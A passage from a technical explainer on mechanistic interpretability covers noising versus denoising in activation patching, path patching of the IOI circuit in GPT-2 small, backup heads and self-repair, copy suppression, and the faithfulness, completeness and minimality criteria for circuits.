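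Most search methods use only noising, so they are more likely to miss interchangeable components than jointly necessary ones. But adding denoising does not guarantee that researchers will find every component. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. If there are three, noising one doesn't change the result because two correct votes remain, and denoising one doesn't change it either because it restores only one correct vote. Testing one component at a time would therefore miss all three. A majority vote can be written as a combination of AND and OR gates, but if a single neuron computes it, the model has no separate gates to patch.

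### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

A second toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why denoising favours late components. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps:

1. Head 0 in layer 0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
2. Neuron 42 in layer 1 reads the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" at that position and raises the logit of "Prize".

The corrupted prompts consist of random English words. Noising identifies the two embeddings, the head and the neuron, because corrupting any one of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output supplies "Nobel" but not "Peace", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves out "Nobel".

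Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean output comes from a run in which information from both words had reached it. The patch includes the results of all the earlier steps but does not show what those steps were. The same applies to any clean output from a late layer, which reflects clean versions of every earlier component it depends on. A successful denoising experiment therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components through which all the relevant information passes. The circuit may contain much more before and after that cross-section.

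The same asymmetry appears when researchers patch connections. To bring back the completion, they need to restore only the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then computes its normal output, which the neuron receives without a further patch. If they instead corrupt everything outside the circuit, they have to leave three connections clean, including the one from the head to the neuron.

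A different corrupted prompt changes which components are sufficient. If the prompt is "X Peace", where X is a random word, the run already contains "Peace", so restoring only the head brings back "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda note that narrow changes to the prompt make denoising more sensitive, which is usually necessary, and make noising less sensitive.

### The two directions on the IOI task

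Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the noising and denoising effects of every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI prompts paired with ABC prompts. Head 9.9 had the largest denoising effect, at 2.575, but its noising effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest. The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads all ranked in the top 26 for noising, but their denoising effects were close to zero, and only head 5.5 ranked in the top 26 for denoising.

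Much of this probably happens because of what the corrupted prompt lacks, as in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. In an ABC run, only a head that carries "Mary" can restore the name, and the signal that a name occurs twice doesn't help without that name. Corrupting head 9.9 in a clean run does less damage because other heads still write "Mary".

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the difference N − D the interaction between a component and the rest of the model. It is positive for an input to an AND gate, negative for an OR gate and zero for an ADDER gate. For head 9.9 it is −2.281. The sign alone is not enough to identify a gate, because the two negative name movers have positive interactions even though they work against the right answer instead of contributing to it jointly with other heads.

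They also prove an upper limit on the interaction. The limit is small if the change of prompt barely alters either the component's output or the signals that go around the component, and it is zero if the later computation is linear over the relevant range. This explains why noising and denoising agree better when the prompts are similar. The rank correlation between the heads' noising and denoising effects was 0.509 with ABC prompts and 0.919 when the corrupted prompt instead exchanged the two names. In GPT-2 medium with ABC prompts, it was only 0.15.

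Close agreement between the two directions doesn't show that the prompts reveal the whole circuit. When the names were exchanged, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which ranks second with ABC prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction in 99 of 129 compiled models, so a method that tests in only one direction may look more reliable on compiled models than it is on trained ones.

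### Total and direct effects

Both directions, as described so far, let all later components respond to the patch. They measure a head's total effect, which includes its direct contribution to the logits and everything that later heads do differently because of it. A small network that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use as an example makes the distinction exact. It has two layers, f₀ and f₁, which add their outputs to a residual stream that starts at x:

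y = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The output of f₀ appears twice, once as a direct contribution to y and once as part of the input to f₁. Let x′ be the corrupted input. A researcher can then replace the output of f₀ in three ways:

- **Total effect:** y = x + f₀(x′) + f₁(x + f₀(x′))
- **Direct effect:** y = x + f₀(x′) + f₁(x + f₀(x))
- **Indirect effect:** y = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x′))

In this network, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which can have opposite signs. If corrupting a head directly lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and causes a later head to add 1.5, the logit difference falls by only 0.5 in total.

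The terms have another meaning in causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics from which patching derives. In that field, the change of prompt is the cause and the head is a mediator. The indirect effect is the part of the prompt change's effect that passes through the head, by any later route, and the direct effect is the rest. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow this usage, so what they call a head's indirect effect is what circuit researchers usually call its total effect.

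### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes in GPT-2 small. The method tests how a sender, usually one head, affects a receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the input of later heads:

1. Run the IOI prompt and the matching ABC prompt, and store the outputs of all heads on both.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output taken from the ABC prompt. Hold every other head at its stored IOI output, but let the MLP layers and layer norms recompute.
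3. Record what the receiver would get in this run. It differs from normal only through routes that avoid other heads.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more, giving the receiver its recorded value and letting everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered run, and average over at least 200 pairs of prompts.

Wang and colleagues first took the final residual stream at END as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Corrupting the direct route from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads help the right answer. Corrupting it from heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these two oppose it.

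"Direct" here means without passing through another head. The route may still run through MLP layers, whereas direct logit attribution excludes such routes. The definition depends on which parts of the model count as components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studies how the same model completes a range of years, treats MLP layers as components too. Researchers can therefore patch the direct route from the MLP layer in layer 10 to the logits and attribute any change to that layer alone.

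### Tracing the S-inhibition heads

Next, Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that control the three name movers. A head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. The later head compares its query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at the positions it can read from, and this sets the attention weights. The values are the vectors it moves. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the name movers' queries at END, because the values seemed only to copy names and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key was unlikely to carry much information about the task.

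Wang and colleagues repeated path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver. Four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, stood out because corrupting their route to the queries lowered the logit difference. When all four routes were corrupted at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the researchers called the four heads S-inhibition heads. Direct attribution would miss them because they affect the logits indirectly, through the name movers.

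One step earlier in the circuit, path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values at S2 identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Further searches along the keys added the two previous-token heads and the three "fuzzy" heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also seemed to affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, but with the opposite sign from their effect on the values. Ablating either head entirely shows only the net effect through both keys and values.

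Path patching identifies the route information takes through a model, but not what that information is. To study the information, Wang and colleagues replaced the complete outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from prompts that changed the repeated name, its position or both, and let the change affect the rest of the model. They measured total effects because later name movers and negative name movers depend on earlier ones.

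The logit difference was 3.55 at baseline. It fell to 2.45 when the S-inhibition heads' information about which name repeats was replaced with information from unrelated names, and to −0.99 when their information about the repeated name's position was reversed. With both reversed, it was −3.16, close to the baseline in size but opposite in sign. The heads thus carry both kinds of information, but position has a larger effect on the logit difference.

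### Mediation or amplification

Path patching can also distinguish two circuits with the same components. In mediation, A affects the output only through B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens the signal. Suppose B copies A, and A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Patch in the clean run | Mediation, output = 2B | Amplification, output = A + B |
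|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupt A and let B respond | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupt B | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupt only the direct route from A to the output | 2 | 1 |

Corrupting either component lowers the output in both circuits, so this test shows that both components matter but not which circuit is present. The size of B's effect differs in this example, but that would be weak evidence in a real model, because a partial loss could also mean that B mediates only some of A's signal and another component carries the rest. The last row distinguishes the circuits, because the direct route has an effect only in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest patching large parts of the model first, then smaller ones, and using path patching last to determine which components affect each other.

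### Heads, edges and positions

Each kind of replacement supports a different claim, illustrated here with head 3.0.

| What the researcher replaces | Claim that a large effect supports |
|---|---|
| The output of 3.0 at every position | The model uses something that the head writes somewhere in the prompt. |
| The output of 3.0 at S2 only | The model uses what the head writes at the second "John". |
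| The edge from 3.0 at S2 to the values of the S-inhibition heads | Those heads use what 3.0 writes there. |

A head can have a large effect at one position and none elsewhere, so ablating it everywhere is not enough to show that it responds to the repeated name. A small effect from ablating the whole head is also not enough to exclude its edges, since two routes with opposite effects may cancel. Nor does a small effect from one edge exclude the head, which may act through others. (Scores for whole circuits also differ between node and edge ablation.)

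Because a model has far more edges than heads, some researchers look for the heads first. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes a search that starts this way, then tests the edges between the remaining components one at a time, working backwards from the last layers. It keeps an edge if corrupting it pushes performance below a threshold. This saves many tests, but if the first stage wrongly drops a component, the search never tests that component's edges.

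Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed how much a claim about edges can add to a claim about heads by studying two induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. In the standard account, a previous-token head supplies an induction head's keys, while the queries and values come directly from the tokens. The researchers fed the two heads the real text through these routes only, and text from a random passage through every other route.

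The researchers scored each account on a scale where 0% means it does no better than assuming that the two heads don't matter, and 100% means it matches the original model's loss on every token. The standard account scored 28.2%. Adding routes through which first-layer heads process the token at their own position raised the score to 48.6%, and adding routes from a few more tokens raised it to 55.2%. The final version, which also let one of the heads recognise words likely to be repeated, scored 73.5%. All four accounts involve the same two induction heads, so ablating those heads could not have shown which account was better.

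## Heads that compensate for ablation and heads that oppose the answer

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference on the IOI task fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the right name to the output. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads in layers 9 to 11 were now moving the name. They selected the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers.

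On normal runs, four of the eight heads closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with zero ablation. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from a baseline of 2.57, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The model may therefore use a head even if ablating it causes only a small drop, because other heads may have compensated for the loss.

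### Direct effect minus compensation

The distinction between direct and total effects gives a simple account of what happened:

total effect = direct effect − compensation

Compensation is the net change in everything after the ablated head. When it reduces the damage, researchers call it self-repair. Compensation is negative for the S-inhibition heads, which affect the answer mostly through the name movers, so the formula is most useful for late heads that affect the answer directly.

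The formula also doesn't distinguish between two quite different arrangements. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate them with a component that writes x, which normally equals u, and a later component that adds f, so that the output is x + f:

- **Erasure:** f = −x. The output is 0 whether or not researchers ablate the first component.
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is u in both cases.

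The first component has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero in both arrangements. With erasure, it never influences the output, whereas with self-repair it produces the whole output on normal runs and the later component replaces it only when it fails. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at what the later component does on normal runs.

### Compensation on factual prompts and ordinary text

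McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time. They scored the logit of the model's top answer relative to the average logit.

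For most layers, ablation did less harm than removing the layer's direct contribution, though it should do at least as much because it can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the top answer, lowered it less.

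Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, so the average across the model was lower. Much of the compensation came from layers opposing the answer less, rather than from a new layer taking over. At layer 23 of 32, for instance, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated one head at a time in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text from the model's training data. They replaced each head's output with its output from other passages, then compared the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the actual change in that logit. In several model families, the model compensated when many of the later heads were ablated, on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

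The compensation was partial on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M has a sizeable direct effect, but that effect hardly predicted how ablation would change the logit. Researchers therefore can't correct ablation scores by assuming a fixed rate of compensation, such as 70%.

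Rushing and Nanda are nevertheless fairly optimistic about finding circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if compensation hides part of their effect. The risk is greater for borderline heads, which researchers may include or exclude depending on how much the model compensates for ablating each one.

### Rescaling by the final layer norm

Some compensation requires no response from any head or neuron. If ablating a head shrinks the residual stream, the final layer norm divides by less and so amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda express this as

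change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · ℓ − (S/S′) · d

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, ℓ is the original logit and d is the head's direct effect. (This version assumes that the replacement output contributes nothing to the logit.)

Suppose that ℓ is 15, d is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The remaining contributions gain 0.30, the loss from the head grows to 0.51, and the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. This change matters less when the score is a logit difference, which is usually smaller than the logit. With a logit difference of 3.56 in place of ℓ, the gain is only 0.07 and the score falls by 0.44.

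Ablating a head that strongly supports the right token tends to shrink the residual stream, because such a head often writes in a similar direction to other components. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the LayerNorm divisor fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No head or MLP layer comes after this head, so the rescaling alone must have caused the rise.

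Rushing and Nanda estimate that the layer norm compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If total self-repair were 60% of the direct effect, for example, the layer norm would account for half of the self-repair. They also limit each token's value to between 0 and 100%, so every negative value counts as zero. They treat the estimate as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

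### Negative heads and copy suppression

The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit difference on the IOI task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that this apparently harmful behaviour is part of copy suppression, a mechanism that usually helps the model. For example, in the sentence "All's fair in love and war", earlier components predict "love" again after "and". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

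They first tested the account on the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. When the residual stream predicts a token, the head's attention score is highest for that same token in 95.7% of cases. The second test uses idealised inputs, which do not fully represent what the head reads in practice.

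They then removed everything the head does on ordinary web text except these two behaviours. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence. The result is unusually strong evidence for what a head does in general, because most circuit research establishes a head's role on only one task.

On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the sentence. Head 10.7 therefore attends to that name and lowers its logit, even though the copied word is the right answer. Ablating the head removes this suppression, so the logit difference rises. The rise may understate the head's role, because head 11.10 also suppresses copying and has a stronger prediction to suppress once 10.7 is ablated.

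Researchers who keep only heads whose ablation lowers the score will leave both negative heads out of the circuit. A probability metric may also fail to detect these heads when the right answer is already unlikely. But they affect the output on ordinary IOI runs, so an account of how the model reaches its score should include them.

Negative heads also contribute to self-repair. If researchers ablate the name movers, the model no longer predicts "Mary" so strongly, and the negative heads have less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation by later heads. (The text describes ablating all three name movers, while a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9.)

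### Neurons that stop erasing

Neurons in MLP layers can behave the same way. Suppose a head adds x to the correct token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the neuron seems to have compensated for 70% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

Researchers found that neurons in the last MLP layer of several models compensate for ablated heads. After they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most usually did so by lowering the correct token's logit less than before. A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

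The neurons that compensate vary from prompt to prompt, however. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons change slightly, and that these changes largely cancel out. It would therefore be hard to identify a fixed set of backup neurons for a head.

### How backup heads take over

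A backup head increases the right answer's logit after the ablation, whereas a negative head reduces its opposition. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output affects the attention of the two kinds of head in opposite ways:

| Head | When name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to her name more | lowers her logit | suppresses her name less |
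| Backup | attends to her name less | raises her logit | copies her name more |

The backup heads must respond to something in the name movers' output other than the direction that raises Mary's logit, but it is not clear what. When McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the output before it reached the backup heads, most of those heads' contributions hardly changed.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can perform the same task, and that the first to perform it also produces a signal that the task is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head performs the task instead. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names, which supports this idea. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups of this kind, so the idea probably applies only to some tasks.

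Two of the original eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, can't fit this explanation. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so 9.0 and 9.7 read the residual stream before 9.6 and 9.9 write to it, and name mover 10.0 is in a later layer. Ablating the name movers therefore can't change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. Wang and colleagues selected backups by their direct effect after the ablation, so their selection can include heads that were already contributing before it.

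### Self-repair and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the compensation on IOI prompts into three parts:

total effect = D − R − B − N

Here D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. Ablating ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of compensation. Other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 of this and reduced copy suppression for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

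They then compared six Pythia models. In each, they zero-ablated enough name-copying heads to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. To measure how much the backup heads helped, they repeated the ablation with the main backup heads held at their normal outputs, and then again with the copy-suppression heads held at their normal outputs too. The table gives the results in logits, and a negative number means the logit difference rose.

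| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall, backups held | Fall, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads that supply most of a logit to the right answer slightly raised the score. A researcher who relied on total effects alone would wrongly conclude that these heads oppose the answer. The three largest models made up for only 32% to 46% of the contribution lost by removing such heads.

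One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. Copy suppression lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model. The backups still help in the larger models, because the logit difference falls further when they can't respond. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the response may be spread over more heads, some of which work against each other, but they haven't tested this.

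These results don't establish that self-repair always declines with size. McGrath and colleagues found much stronger compensation in their 7B model than Gupta and colleagues found in the 6.9B Pythia model. But McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and tested factual recall, while Gupta and colleagues ablated selected heads and tested the IOI task. Either of these differences could explain the gap. Gupta and colleagues report the same trend in OPT, a second family of models, but again on the IOI task.

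### A function of the model or an artefact of ablation

A model can compensate for an ablated head even though it never loses one in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues guessed that this ability comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero. A model trained this way could learn to work with parts missing.

Dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without it and still showed strong compensation, as did the Pythia models. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia, although it was weaker than in GPT-2. Dropout could account for that difference, but the models also differ in other ways, such as whether they use the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small.

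McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that still work without them. Rushing and Nanda are more sceptical that training selects for self-repair. The layer norm compensates as a by-product of its arithmetic, and they suspect that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of putting the model in a state it never normally reaches.

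Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether compensating components switch on after an ablation or continue to respond as usual. They used four models with seven to nine billion parameters, and pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal that separated "True" from "False". Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of this signal gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how much other components contributed to the right verdict at each strength.

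Write λ for the strength of the signal, with λ = 1 on a normal run, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when it has its value from the opposite statement. Over this range, most components followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The contribution of a component with an abrupt switch would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, the slope was negative, so the component contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between reasonably well.

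A component that responds linearly to the signal can look like a dormant backup. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the component contributes nothing on a normal run and 1 when the signal is gone. It would seem to have switched on after an ablation, even though the same linear relationship holds in both runs. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues' intervention could reach fit a straight line, all with negative slopes.

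These results make a special repair response less likely, at least for the components that follow the line. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the counts don't show how common the pattern is in the whole model. The results also don't explain why training produced these slopes. The slopes might have developed because they made the model robust, or because they prevent overconfident predictions, as copy suppression seems to do.

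Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results need not conflict, because reversing a signal can leave the residual stream about as large as before, whereas removing a head's output often shrinks it.

The compensation is therefore partly an artefact of ablation, because the rescaling depends heavily on the kind of ablation. It is also partly a function of the model, because the links between heads exist on normal runs too, where copy suppression is useful. Calling the effect "repair" is misleading only if the word implies that the model detects damage and responds to it.

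### Whether a backup head belongs to the circuit

Wang and colleagues include the eight backups in their circuit, but the case for doing so depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. If it should contain the heads that produce the answer on normal IOI prompts, a head that contributes nothing there doesn't belong. If it should also predict what happens when parts of the model fail, leaving out the backups gives the wrong answer, because the circuit would then break when the name movers are removed and the full model would not. (Completeness is the formal version of this test.)

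McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether responsibility for an effect belongs to the component that produces it in the intact model or to those that would take over if that component were ablated. Both answers describe real causal facts. A researcher who wants to remove an ability from a model needs to know about the backup components, while one who wants to explain a particular output may not.

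Whether a backup head is dormant also depends on the prompts. Rushing and Nanda observed the backup heads moving names on ordinary text, so these heads do not act only when other heads are ablated. Listing them separately, and stating which ablation made them matter, would be more informative than including them in the circuit without qualification.

### Detecting compensation and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to ablate several heads together, so that interchangeable heads can't compensate for one another. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the sets get larger. Joint ablation also disturbs the model more than a single ablation, and researchers can't tell from the result how to divide the damage among the heads.

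Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a known set of important heads. They ablate every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known set removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows:

growth = effect with the known set removed − effect in the intact model

The effect here is how much the model's whole output changes, so researchers don't have to choose a wrong answer to compare with the correct one. If the known set is the three name movers, 141 heads remain, and the method needs about two runs for each.

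When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ordinary single ablation. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on removing the name movers in particular. The top of the ranking still mixed backups with other heads, and the test treated Wang and colleagues' list of backups, which includes heads 9.0 and 9.7, as the correct answer.

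Gong and colleagues also prove that joint ablation is sometimes necessary. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same output, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on those measurements can separate them. The weakness of their method is that researchers have to supply the known set, and they may not know which heads to include if compensation has already hidden them.

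Another remedy, which adds almost no computation, is to freeze the final layer norm at its value from the normal run. This removes the rescaling, but later heads and neurons can still compensate. The frozen run also no longer gives the output the model would produce after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation, since it can change the size of the residual stream the most.

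Direct logit attribution and path patching to the logits exclude changes in later heads, so both would identify the name movers despite the backup heads. However, both methods miss heads that act indirectly, such as the S-inhibition heads.

A large direct effect can make a component look more important than it is. In the erasure example, the first component writes strongly towards the answer, but the second always cancels it, so the first has no influence on the output. Comparing the direct effect with the total effect shows that something downstream changed. To find out what, researchers can hold the responding heads at their normal outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did, but they first have to identify those heads.

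## Testing a whole circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Ablating heads one at a time or in small groups gives researchers a list of candidates. To test whether the list accounts for the behaviour as a whole, they turn the experiment around, keeping the listed heads and ablating the others. Wang and colleagues measured the result on the IOI task with the average logit difference:

F(C) = E_{x∼IOI}[ LD(x) with every head outside C ablated ]

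They replaced the ablated outputs with means over the ABC prompts. Write M for the full model, so that F(M) = 3.56, and K for a set of heads from the circuit. C∖K is then the circuit without those heads, and M∖K is the full model without them. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
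- **Completeness:** the incompleteness score |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K, so that the circuit and the model respond alike when they lose the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some K without v for which the minimality score |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that every head matters under some condition.

(The minimality formula comes from the caption of their plot, because the version in their main text has a misprint.)

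### Why faithfulness is not enough

Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and combines their outputs with an OR. Suppose the model scores 3 if at least one circuit works and 0 if neither does. A researcher who has found only C₁ will measure F(C₁) = 3, the same as F(M), so C₁ is perfectly faithful even though it leaves out half of the mechanism.

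The completeness test detects the omission. If K is all of C₁, then C₁∖K is empty and scores 0, while M∖K still contains C₂ and scores 3. The incompleteness score is the difference between the two, 3.

The same example shows why the minimality formula needs a set K. The correct circuit is C₁ and C₂ together, but removing one component of C₁ doesn't change the score, because C₂ still works. If the researcher removes C₂ first, removing that component lowers the score from 3 to 0.

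### How the IOI circuit scored

The circuit of 26 heads scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it retained 87% of the model's score.

Researchers can't test completeness in full because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, then whole classes such as the name movers, and finally sets found by a greedy search. At each step, the search drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and removed the one with the largest effect.

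The random sets and the classes gave small incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores as high as 3.09. This means that after the same few heads were removed from both, the circuit and the model differed by nearly as much as the model's original score of 3.56. The search gives only a lower bound on the highest incompleteness score, so other sets may be worse. The sets it found also mix heads from several classes, which makes it hard to tell what the circuit lacks. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

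All 26 heads passed the minimality test, with scores of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. The table shows six of them.

| Head tested (v) | Heads removed beforehand (K) | Score before removing v | Score after | Change as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 10.7 | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 9.9 | none | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 5.8 | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
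| 9.6 | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | all name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

The minimality test is much easier to pass than the completeness test. A circuit is complete only if it passes for every K, whereas a head needs just one K to count as necessary, and the researchers could choose a favourable one. The evidence that head 9.0 is necessary is a change of 0.04 logits when it was removed from a circuit that had already lost most of its score. Head 9.6 is a name mover, yet removing it raised the score. It still passed because the formula ignores the sign of the change.

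The row for head 9.9 is also puzzling. No heads were removed beforehand, so the score should equal the intact circuit's, which is 3.10 if the gap between the circuit and the full model is 0.46. The paper's table lists 2.62, or 74% of the full model's score. The two experiments may have used different samples of prompts, which can change the score considerably.

### A smaller circuit that looks more faithful

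Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit that leaves out the negative heads, the backup heads and the three fuzzy heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, but its gap to the full model was only 0.1, which makes it the better circuit if judged by faithfulness alone.

The naive circuit's omissions probably offset one another, so it can score close to the model despite the missing heads. In the minimality results, the full circuit without its two negative heads scores 4.07, above the model's 3.56. Leaving out the backup and fuzzy heads as well brings the score back down, because those heads mostly add to it.

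The naive circuit did worse on completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the model often kept far more of its score. Removing the name movers, for example, leaves the naive circuit with no heads to move the name, because it lacks the model's backup heads.

This comparison favours the full circuit less than it seems. Wang and colleagues had selected the backup heads by removing the name movers, so testing completeness by removing the same class repeats the experiment that produced the circuit, and a good score is not independent evidence. Both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores under the greedy search, which was not used to build either one.

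### Problems with the definitions

Niels and Iván, who studied these criteria in a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, found that the formulas can conflict with the ideas behind them. When K is empty, the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness score, |F(C) − F(M)|, so completeness includes faithfulness as a special case. An unfaithful circuit is then always incomplete, even if its only fault is a harmful extra component.

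In one example, node A does the whole task, and two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. The example uses zero ablation, so removing only one of the two constant nodes ruins the result. The circuit of all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal, but so is A alone. The circuit of A and the −1 node is incomplete, and removing the −1 node makes it complete.

Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides it into nodes. If the two constant nodes are treated as one, the merged node always outputs 0 and removing it has no effect, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. Niels and Iván suggest testing minimality on groups of nodes for this reason. Mean ablation would remove the problem in this example because it leaves constant outputs unchanged, but the problem would return if the two nodes wrote opposite amounts that varied between prompts.

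Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler completeness test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They ablate the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour the rest of the model can still produce, with 0 as the ideal result. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they found circuits of about 200 MLP neurons with close to perfect scores on both faithfulness and this version of completeness.

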